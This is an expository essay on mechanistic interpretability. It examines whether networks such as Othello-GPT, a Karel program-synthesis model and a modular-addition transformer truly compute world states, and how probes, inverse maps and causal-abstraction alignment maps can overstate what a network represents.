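A person with the record of a game would replay it, flipping the trapped discs after each move and using the resulting board for the next. Othello-GPT can't do this, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers. At each move, a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier moves, but nothing from higher layers. If the network finishes the board for move 20 in its fifth layer, that board is available at move 21 only from the sixth layer on, and by then the board for move 21 should be finished too. A commenter on the online research report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) made this point and concluded that the network has to build each board from partly finished information about earlier ones.

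The easy part of computing the board is finding the occupied squares, which attention heads in the first layer do by copying the squares played so far into the current position. Nanda and colleagues compared what the heads write for each square with the probe's direction for "this square is empty" and found an average cosine similarity of −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. A probe could separate empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the heads had run and 98.9% afterwards. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player about to move and others only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network labelling squares "mine" and "yours".

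Linear probes could also tell which discs the latest move had flipped. Nanda and colleagues scored these probes by F1, which is high only if a probe identifies most of the flipped discs and wrongly flags few others. F1 rose from 75% at the earliest layer to 97% at the best one. The researchers then picked a disc that had just changed colour and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square. If the network uses this variable, it should now predict the moves that would be legal had the disc kept its old colour. Measured against those moves, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Editing the board directly lowers the average to about 0.10, so the flipped-disc variable matters but is probably not the only source of the new colours. A program that replays games would need this variable to get from one board to the next. The network cannot replay games, so Nanda and colleagues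 did not expect to find the variable there.

Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts become available then, because few squares are empty and each empty square is more likely to be legal, so knowing which squares are empty and what surrounds them may be enough. The probes also become less accurate towards the end, possibly because the network no longer needs a perfect board. Alternatively, it may have learned the shortcuts because it struggles to compute one. Editing its internal board after move 30 still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network still uses the board late in the game.

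### A bag of heuristics

Lin and colleagues looked for the rules the network uses to compute the board. Each layer contains 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream. For example, if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in the second layer pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

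A4 is on the top edge, and the other three squares lie below it in the same column. A disc on the edge can trap others in only five directions, so if the two squares below it are occupied, the trapped line probably runs down the column. The rule is a guess, because the move may have trapped discs along the edge instead, in which case B4 or C4 can still belong to the player about to move. The neuron fires anyway, and the model needs more layers to get those squares right. A first-layer neuron suppresses that neuron when B4 has not been played. The rule applies only to these squares, and the same pattern elsewhere would need other neurons.

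Lin and colleagues also found neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a move legal. A corner has 18 such patterns, because a move there can trap one to six discs in each of three directions. Of the 1,036 patterns they count across the board, neurons devoted to a single move in the fifth to seventh layers detected 75.2% almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99). With all neurons included and an F1 threshold of 0.9, the share was 90.6%. The total is correct only if it includes 76 patterns for the four centre squares, where nobody can play, so the coverage of useful patterns may be somewhat higher.

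Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5% and hardly changed the probabilities of other squares. Switching them off in the eighth layer raised the corresponding move's probability by 15%. Lin and colleagues think the eighth-layer neurons lower the probabilities of legal moves because the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which also helps predict legal moves because nobody can reach a corner in the first few moves.

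The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT has learned a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not exclude a more compact algorithm running alongside. The evidence is stronger for the rules that read the board than for the rules that compute it, for which they worked out one example in detail. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, the working note behind that example, calls it a natural hypothesis that many similar circuits together compute the board, but leaves the verification for later.

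### How much the rules explain

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes a way to find such rules without inspecting neurons by hand. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of at most four yes-or-no questions. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move, or the discs that move flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Rule-like neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers.

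The researchers then replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees. The network's accuracy stayed high, but it fell sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values. They also ran a stricter test of whether each neuron does what its tree describes. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, for example one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first. The probability the network gave the move fell by 0.057 on average in positions where only the first pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 where only the second did.

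The contrast was larger for severe drops in probability. When the squares around the centre were excluded, the move lost at least 90% of its probability in 34.4% of the positions with the first pattern and 7.9% of those with the second. The paper's summary reports a fivefold to tenfold difference, but that holds only for the strictest measures and without the central squares. In about two thirds of the positions with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons that supposedly led the network to treat it as legal, so the network must have other ways of finding it.

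Small decision trees also could not describe more than half the neurons in the sixth layer. Some of these neurons may follow longer rules, and some may only make sense in groups. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) defines rules that follow a line of one player's discs in a given direction until it reaches one of the other player's. The decision-tree researchers cite Maar's work for circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their own method cannot capture.

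The trees received the true board, and trees that used the probes' readings of the board did about as well. So the trees recovered rules about the board. A neuron that responds to "this square is empty, the next is yours, the one after is mine" can only work if an earlier part of the network has computed the state of those squares.

### When a heap of rules is a board

A second commenter under Lin and colleagues' report objected to the contrast between heuristics and algorithms. In a computer's adder circuit, each component performs only a trivial operation on a few bits, but together the components add two numbers. A parallel machine that checks every line on an Othello board at once would look just as fragmented. The commenter proposed asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules.

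Othello's rule for legal moves can be stated in one sentence, and it generates all the patterns that make a move legal. The network has neurons for at least three quarters of these patterns, which is roughly what one would expect from a parallel implementation of the rule. Nobody has made a comparable count for the rules that build the board.

Replacing the residual stream with a summary of the board can also test the reply. If many rules write to one board and many others read from it, then at some depth the replacement should change the predictions little. If the rules instead run separately from moves to predictions, it should ruin them.

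Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, carried out this replacement on an Othello network that they trained themselves, with the same design as the original. They trained a small network g, which they call an inverse map, to predict the activation z from the board s, whereas a probe predicts the board from the activation. To edit the board, they overwrote the whole activation at the current position with z* = g(s*), where s* is the board they wanted.

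This worked after the fourth and fifth layers, where it reduced the error in the predicted moves by up to 62%. After any other layer, it made the predictions worse than no edit, although probes read the board more accurately with each layer up to the last. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the network assembles the board state up to about the fifth layer and then works out the legal moves from it. The depth matches Baldwin's test, which left open whether later layers also used earlier positions. Brodjian and colleagues checked this by preventing the last layers from reading any earlier position. Blocking the last two layers raised the loss by 0.013 nats (a nat is a unit of log loss equal to about 1.44 bits), blocking the last three raised it by 0.076, and blocking four or more raised it by at least 0.258. The network's total loss is 2.03 nats, so by the fifth layer the current position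 already holds nearly all the information the network needs.

The decision-tree researchers tested whether the network also stores a second copy of the board. They removed the probe's directions for each square from the activations after the sixth layer and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate. They treat this as chance and as proof that the representation is unique. But a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about half the time, so unless they balanced the three classes, something other than missing information lowered the accuracy. A linear probe would also miss a second copy stored in nonlinear form.

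Together, the fragments form an approximate representation of the board, at least in the middle of this network. Some predictions bypass it, but a large part of the computation uses it.

### Several games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on mixtures of two games, which shows whether a board belongs to the rules that produced it. They started from ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, and added three games:

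- **NoMidFlip** has the usual rules, except that a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. It differs from Classic only when a line contains three or more discs.
- **DelFlank** lets players move next to any disc of their own colour, starts from a more open position, and removes trapped discs from the board.
- **Iago** is Classic with the names of the squares scrambled, so that each token stands for a different square.

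The networks had the usual eight layers and were trained on 20 million games of each kind. Each network predicted almost as well as possible in both of its games.

Chawla and colleagues trained separate linear probes for the two games in each mixed network and compared their directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.95 for Classic and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, and about 0.67 for Classic and DelFlank. Rotating one set of directions as a whole to fit the other raised the similarity for Classic and DelFlank above 0.90 in most layers. Random directions reach 0.68 after such a rotation, so 0.90 is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, but it is still well above chance.

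Edits show more clearly that the networks reuse the board. Adding a Classic probe's directions during a DelFlank game changed the predicted moves nearly as well as adding the directions of DelFlank's own probe. The later layers can still use a board in Classic's format, even though discs disappear in DelFlank and its rule for legal moves is different. This is hardly surprising for NoMidFlip, since its boards are usually the same as in Classic.

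Iago is played like Classic, but its squares have different names. The raw similarity between Classic and Iago probes was 0.03, which is chance, and a rotation raised it to 0.98. Chawla and colleagues then estimated one rotation for the entire residual stream from a set of training games. They ran the network on new Classic games and rotated the activations at a single layer. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, wherever they applied the rotation except after the last layer. It had evidently learned to play both games the same way, with a different set of square names for each.

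Sharing a board representation is a problem when the same record of moves is legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but produces different boards. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture of the legal moves in each game. The mixed network represents the two boards nearly identically on squares where they usually match and separates them on squares where they tend to differ. By the last layer, the probability that a square differed between the boards accounted for 95% of the variation in the distance between its two representations.

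Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the games to a small circuit. Neurons in the fourth layer respond to squares on which the two games disagree, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes the result on. They steered this circuit on records that were legal in both games. Without steering, moves legal only in Classic received 0.48 of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the games. Steering could raise this share to 0.68 or lower it to 0.01.

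The network trained on a mixture of Classic and DelFlank, by contrast, had almost no practice with records legal in both games, because fewer than about one in 20 million random DelFlank games is still legal in Classic after move 12. Given such a record, it computed the Classic board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering in the second layer raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%, but steering in the fifth layer had essentially no effect on the predicted moves. The network therefore maintains two boards only when the training data often require both.

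### Four versions of Othello

Brodjian and colleagues trained a separate network for each set of rules, which lets us test when a network forms an editable board. They changed two rules, separately and together. One change lets a player place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, including diagonally. The other removes flipping. A move flips 2.2 discs on average in standard Othello, but only 0.27 with the new placement rule and flipping still on.

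With standard placement and no flipping, the discs in every game follow the same checkerboard pattern. Colours alternate along rows and columns from the start, so every line that a move traps holds exactly one disc, and the new disc lands two squares away from a disc of the same colour. A disc's square therefore determines its colour.

They measured decodability by probe skill, the share of a trivial guesser's errors that a probe avoids. For editability, they changed the colour of one disc after 20 moves and used three methods. Probe injection makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to the new board,

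z* = z + αW⁺(s* − f(z)),

where f is the probe, W⁺ the pseudoinverse of its weights and α a step size. Gradient steering is the method Li and colleagues used on the original network. The inverse map overwrites the activation. The score, called the edit index, compares the prediction after the edit with the correct answers for the edited and the unedited board, counting only squares whose legality should change:

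edit index = (d_unedited − d_edited) / (d_unedited + d_edited).

Each d is the distance from the prediction to one of the two correct answers. A perfect edit scores +1, and a prediction that still matches the old board scores −1. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the error over all squares falls by at least a quarter.

| Rules | Linear probe on the moves | Linear probe on the network | Probe injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
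|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

All four networks come within 0.02 nats of the best possible loss, and probes can read the board from each of them. The last network has the highest probe score, but that perfect score comes from the input, and the same probe also scores 1.000 on an untrained network. Training adds to what a linear probe can read only in the two games with flipping, and those are also the only games in which any method edits the board reliably.

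The likely reason is that a network forms a board when prediction is hard without one. In standard Othello, the owner of D5 depends on a long chain of captures and must be known to check whether any move through D5 is legal. Computing the owner once and reusing the result avoids repeating that work. If discs never change colour, the network can get a disc's owner from the move that placed it whenever the owner is needed. An additional test supports this explanation. In the game with adjacent placement and no flipping, Brodjian and colleagues applied the edit at both the current position and the position where the disc was placed. The inverse map's index rose from −0.03 to +0.40, so part of the information had apparently stayed at the older position.

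The edits might have failed only because they produced unreachable boards. Without flipping, no legal game leads to a board with a single disc recoloured. To test this explanation, Brodjian and colleagues swapped the colours of two discs at once, which can produce a reachable board under adjacent placement. The inverse map then scored +0.88, but both probe methods still failed. The original one-disc edits can also work, even though the resulting boards are unreachable. An inverse map trained only on positions after 20 moves scored +0.86 on them. It also worked after 18 and 22 moves, but failed completely after 19 and 21, when the other player is about to move.

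The network therefore seemed "not editable" partly because of the limits of the editing method. It does have activations that correspond to the edited board, but no single map from boards to activations works for both players' turns, as one does in standard Othello. In the checkerboard game, none of the edits tried worked. It is hard to say what a successful edit would do there, since the training data never show how a disc of the wrong colour would affect play.

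The DelFlank result from MetaOthello is hard to reconcile with the result from the adjacent-placement game. Both games use the same rule for legal moves, yet Chawla and colleagues could edit DelFlank boards by adding probe directions, while Brodjian and colleagues had little success with similar methods on the adjacent-placement game. Training on Classic at the same time may have given the DelFlank board a format it would not otherwise have had. Removing discs also makes the board depend on its history in a way that rare flips do not. Four sets of rules and one network design are weak evidence for a general law about simplicity.

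### Moving discs

Brodjian and colleagues found a different kind of gap between reading and editing in a world they call Rayworld. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer at one end sees them along a fan of 128 rays. Each frame is a row of 128 numbers, one per ray, giving the brightness of the disc that the ray hits, if any. The same transformer, with a different input and output, predicts the next frame. The frames don't include a disc's distance, but a nearer disc covers more rays.

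The latent variables are the positions and velocities of the discs. A linear probe scored 0.872 on the trained network, 0.738 on an untrained network and 0.305 on the raw frames. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.973 on the trained network and 0.945 on the untrained one. Most of what the probes could read therefore depended little on training.

The researchers edited the world by moving one disc to a random place. The table gives the edit index for several versions. In one, discs sometimes vanish for a few frames, so the network has to keep track of them while they are out of sight. In another, the observer has only five rays and the discs are larger.

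| World | Description of the discs | Probe injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 rays | coordinates | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| 128 rays, vanishing discs | coordinates | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| 5 rays | coordinates | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |
| 5 rays | categories | +0.51 | +0.60 | +0.91 |

Probe injection can make the linear probe's output match the new position exactly without moving the disc in the predicted frame. In the first section's terms, the coordinates are decodable, but the network does not use them in the form that the probe extracts. However, using the inverse map makes the network draw the disc in its new position.

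It probably does so without touching any representation of position. Passing each layer's activations straight to the output layer produces a rough version of the next frame after the third layer and most of it after the fifth. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the network shifts its recent frames along and then refines the picture, without forming a map of the area. If so, the inverse map succeeds by writing a half-finished picture. They also trained a separate network of the same size to draw frames directly from positions, and it scored +0.61, about the same as the inverse map. The categories in the table also support this explanation, because they group positions that look alike to the observer and so describe what the observer sees more than where the observer is.

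An inverse map can therefore control a network's output using a variable that the network does not represent, because the map itself may convert that variable into a form the network uses. The same doubt applies to the Othello result, but less strongly, for two reasons. A map that supplied finished predictions should work best in the last layers, but the Othello map fails there. Simple probe edits also work at the same depth as the map.

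Brodjian and colleagues use the causal state, the smallest summary of the past that permits the best possible predictions, to explain the difference between the two worlds. In standard Othello, that summary is close to the board. In Rayworld, it may leave out much of the information about the discs' exact positions, because different positions can produce the same frames. If so, a network that must predict more should keep more of that information. They tested this by drawing each frame from a new viewpoint and revealing the viewpoint only after the network had processed the previous frame. The step that drew the next frame could use only the activations from the previous frame's place in the sequence.

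With eight rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for probe injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller and neither method reached the threshold for success. The gain disappeared when the drawing step had access to the whole history, because the network could then compute what was needed after receiving the viewpoint.

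## Program states: is the model or the probe doing the work?

A probe, like an inverse map, may compute a variable that the network itself does not. Suppose a network processes a program's commands one after another, and a probe on its activations correctly predicts where a robot following those commands would be. The network may have computed that position, or its activations may contain little more than a record of the commands so far. In the second case, the probe, which was trained on correct positions, may compute the position from that record.

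A transformer can easily keep such a record, as the first layer of Othello-GPT does with the squares played so far. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the usual set of 45. If "love" gets the tag for adverbs, it keeps that tag in every sentence. There is no reason for a network to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

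On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% accurate on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was barely better on real tags but much better at learning random ones, so its accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy to 80.6% on random tags but only to 97.2% on real ones.

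The control score also depends on the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored 96.6% on real tags with a selectivity of 31.4 points, so its accuracy on random tags was only about 65%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its own probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it look unselective, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise.

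*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule.

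Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of their main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

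But random labels cannot test the token-record objection, which is that the probe computes the robot's position by applying the meaning of each command in the record. With random labels, the commands have no meaning to apply, so the probe can only memorise. It may do this badly and still be able to add up left and right turns. To test the objection, we need labels that can be computed from the record but that the network had no reason to compute.

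### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) constructs such labels for Karel, an educational programming language. A Karel program steers a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. The paper's version has an eight-by-eight grid and five commands: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `pickMarker` and `putMarker`. It has no loops or conditionals, so each command produces exactly one new state.

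They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text listed the five input grids with their output grids, followed by the program, but never showed the states between input and output. They trained a transformer with 350 million weights from scratch to predict the next token in these texts.

They then gave the model 10,000 new sets of input and output grids and let it write the programs. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs produced the right output for all five inputs. Halfway through training, about 10% did, and most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

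While the model wrote a program, the researchers recorded its activations, averaged them over the layers, and ran the program so far on the input grids. They trained probes to predict three features of the resulting state from these activations: the direction the robot faces, its position relative to its starting square, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Each probe's score is the geometric mean of its three accuracies. On the "current" state, meaning the state after the command that the model is about to write, a linear probe scored 63.2, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3.

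Over the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together. That is weak evidence that the model uses the states, since many things improve together during training. High scores can also mean little. At one point early in training, the model answered every set of grids with the same nine `pickMarker` commands, which left the probes almost nothing to predict.

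Jin and Rinard also checked whether the model was recalling states from its training data. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training data never included the output of a shorter program. The largest probe still identified the robot's direction 87% to 89% of the time after each of the first five commands. Either the model or the probe was therefore computing the direction.

### Changing what the commands mean

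To test whether the model or the probe was computing the program states, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands. They kept the programs and the model's activations, ran the programs again with the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new states from the old activations. If the activations only record the grids and commands, a new probe should be able to learn the new meanings as easily as the old probe learned the original ones. If the model has computed the states with the original meanings, the old probe only has to read them, while the new probe has to do more computation to predict the new states.

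They tried two sets of new meanings, which they call "flip" and "adversarial". The flipped meanings only exchange left and right.

| Command | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |

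Suppose the robot starts facing north on a grid without obstacles. The next table traces a program of five commands. The two numbers are the robot's distances east and north of its start, in squares.

| Command | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | (0, 0), east | (0, 0), west | (0, 1), north |
| `move` | (1, 0), east | (−1, 0), west | (0, 1), west |
| `turnLeft` | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |
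| `move` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (0, 1), west |
| `putMarker` | (1, 1), north | (−1, 1), north | (0, 1), south |

The new probes did worse at every size. These are the scores for the current state at the end of training.

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

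Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of the tokens. The comparison with the flipped meanings is the fairest, because they describe a mirror-image world that is exactly as hard to compute from such a record as the original. If the activations held only that record, the linear probe should have scored about the same under both meanings, but it scored 5.9 points lower under the flipped ones.

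For the flipped meanings, the gap shrinks from 5.9 points to 2.3 and then 1.7 as the probes get stronger. This may be because a strong probe can interpret a record under any meanings, in which case it may also be doing much of the interpretation for the original ones. Or the model may have computed the original states, and a strong probe can easily convert them into the flipped ones. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, so a small gap is not evidence that the model computed nothing. But the model's contribution is least certain for the highest score, 82.3.

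The gap for the adversarial meanings rises from 10.1 points for the linear probe to 12.4 with one hidden layer, then falls to 6.2 with two. It is only 3.1 points for the largest probe one state back, at the result of the commands the model has already written, where the probe scored 85.6 with the original meanings and 82.5 with the adversarial ones. The model had no reason to compute where a robot would be if `putMarker` meant "turn left". Nor could the probe have worked this out from the original states alone, because the three features don't show how often the program picked up or put down a marker. The activations must therefore contain a fairly complete record of the commands, from which a probe with two hidden layers can compute the adversarial states. So the objection is right that the record exists, though the activations may also contain the states.

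### How much the gap can prove

The adversarial meanings may be harder to compute from any record. Two of the five commands turn the robot under the original meanings, and four do under the adversarial ones, so if all commands are equally common, the chance that a single command leaves the robot's direction unchanged falls from three in five to one in five. A probe that knows very little can therefore guess direction much better under the original meanings. In a variant of the experiment, Jin and Rinard break the gap down by feature for a linear probe. Over the first five commands, most of the gap was in direction, which the adversarial meanings make harder to predict. It was 9 to 25 points for direction, less than 5 for position and less than 2 for obstacles.

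The output grids in the prompt cause a different problem, because they show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A probe for the original states can use them as a hint, especially near the end of a program. The prompt contains no such hint for the flipped or adversarial states, so the original probe has an advantage even if the model never computes an intermediate state.

Jin and Rinard ran a variant of the experiment to test whether the model or the probe computes the program states. They replaced every output grid with an empty one and had the model process the programs that had generated the original grids, instead of writing its own. For the current state, the gap between original and flipped meanings fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 points, depending on the probe. The gap between original and adversarial meanings remained large, at 7.0 to 12.5 points.

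The current state is hard to predict in this variant because the next command is random. The previous state avoids this problem. For that state, hiding the outputs lowered the linear probe's score for the original meanings from 64.4 to 60.5, while its score for the flipped meanings hardly changed, from 59.9 to 59.8. The original meanings' advantage therefore shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7.

Jin and Rinard reply that the flipped meanings are a very demanding comparison, because a probe can often get the flipped state by reflecting the original one. But the linear probe could have done the same when the output grids were visible, and it still fell well short. The output grids probably account for much of the gap in the main experiment. Alternatively, the model may track states mainly to reach a given output, and stop doing so when no output is given. Prompts with empty output grids are also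 unlike anything in its training data, so its behaviour on them may not be typical.

The experiment also didn't edit the model's activations. To test whether the model uses the states, researchers could change the robot's position in the activations halfway through a program and let the model continue. If the model uses the position, the remaining commands should lead from the new square to the target. Without such a test, the program states don't meet the causal condition that the Othello board meets. Jin and Rinard's results make it likely that the model computes part of the program state, but they don't establish how much.

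### When the edit does the work

A successful edit would be stronger evidence, but it can have the same weakness as a strong probe. Many researchers use a framework called causal abstraction to test whether a network implements an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable, such as whether two shapes are the same. The researcher looks for a reversible function, called an alignment map, that converts the activations into new coordinates, some of which should correspond to the variable. The researcher then does activation patching in these coordinates, replacing the variable's coordinates in one run with those from another and converting the result back into an activation. Finally, the researcher checks whether the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

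The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search, the usual method for finding the map, trains the map to maximize this accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for practically any network and any algorithm. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task, that there are at most countably many inputs, and that the network has enough units in each layer to match the algorithm's steps. The proof depends mostly on two further assumptions, that every input produces a different activation at every layer and that every possible output has some activation that produces it. A sufficiently complicated map can then distinguish every input by its activation and arrange the coordinates so that each swap leads to an activation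 that produces the required answer. Such a map can contain the algorithm even if the network doesn't compute it.

They then trained such maps and found that the problem also arises in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", where the right answer is Ana. The algorithm's intermediate variable is the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with language models whose weights were random, and less accurately with trained models that were too small to learn the task. None of these models solves the task, so the maps succeeded even when one of the theorem's assumptions was false.

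Sutter and colleagues also followed a model with 410 million weights through its training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but their most complex map achieved near-perfect alignment at every stage, including before training. Alignment with linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, and Sutter and colleagues tend to prefer them, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned some of the task too.

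One answer is to test the map on new cases. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting and does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. Their maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test used different names from those in training. A map that captured how the network represents the order of names should work whichever names are used. The test is useful, but a map could also pass it by learning the algorithm itself in a more general form.

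Another answer is to restrict the maps in advance. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the problem to one raised by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states counts, far too many physical systems implement far too many computations. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps, which should be chosen for how well the resulting explanations support generalisation and prediction. In an earlier experiment, Geiger and other colleagues studied a network that judged whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. They could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could match them after rotating the activations. A rotation is much less able than an arbitrary function to compute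 the algorithm itself.

A linear map can still make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't follow. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how this can happen when an activation contains one direction that distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction that changes the output. A map can link the two, so that swapping the first also moves the activation along the second. They demonstrated this with an invented rule, under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one ("the woman are"). Language models don't follow this rule, but the researchers found a linear map through which swapping the subject's gender pushed the model towards the other form of the verb, as if it did.

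Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case when they studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm for addition has a variable for carrying the one, so removing the carry in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not isolate this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could. When they removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so this alone doesn't prove that the model had never used those dimensions.

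The position of unedited activations provides a further check. For real agreement between subject and verb, they lie in the region that produces the corresponding verb form. For the carry, unedited activations with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the two-dimensional plane, but only movement along the other diagonal changed the answer. So without edits, the presence or absence of a carry did not put an activation in a region with a different output.

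The additive Othello edits are less exposed to this problem, because Nanda and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board and never adjusted them to make the edits succeed. Sutter and colleagues speculate that an ordinary linear probe could also pick up a direction that happens to steer an unrelated output. But in Othello, that coincidence would have to recur for many squares, and each edit would have to correctly change which moves the model predicts as legal.

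## Modular addition: a Fourier representation of unordered symbols

Probes and alignment maps can learn part of a task themselves, but in a small enough network researchers can do without them and work out the algorithm from the weights. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, called the modulus. Clocks work this way: three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The task is to compute

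c = (a + b) mod p,

the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For p = 7, 3 and 5 add up to 1, because 8 leaves a remainder of 1.

### Symbols without an order

The network receives each number as a token, not a quantity. The token is encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Any two of these vectors are √2 apart, so 3 is no closer to 4 than to 6. Replacing the seven numbers with the names of seven animals would not change how well the network learns.

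The table of answers contains the order of the symbols. Suppose we had only the table for p = 7, with animal names in place of the numbers. We could identify 0, because adding it changes nothing. We could then pick any other symbol and keep adding it. Since 7 is prime, this would take us through every symbol once before we returned to 0, so it would arrange the symbols in a circle. Picking the symbol for 1 would give the circle 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and picking the symbol for 2 would give 0, 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5.

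The table fits both circles equally well. If a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so doubling every number leaves the table unchanged. A network could therefore learn from the table that the symbols form a circle, but not which of the possible circles to use.

For p = 2, modular addition is the exclusive-or of the first section. For every larger p, the inputs likewise give a linear predictor no usable information about the answer. A linear predictor scores each possible answer by adding a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, so right answers get the same average score as wrong ones over the whole table.

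### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113. The network receives a, b and an equals sign, passes them through four attention heads and a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units, and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

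The algorithm they found begins by placing each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The network's embedding, which is the table of vectors it learns for its tokens, turns a into the point

(cos(wa), sin(wa)),

and does the same with b. The network then combines the two points using the identities for adding angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

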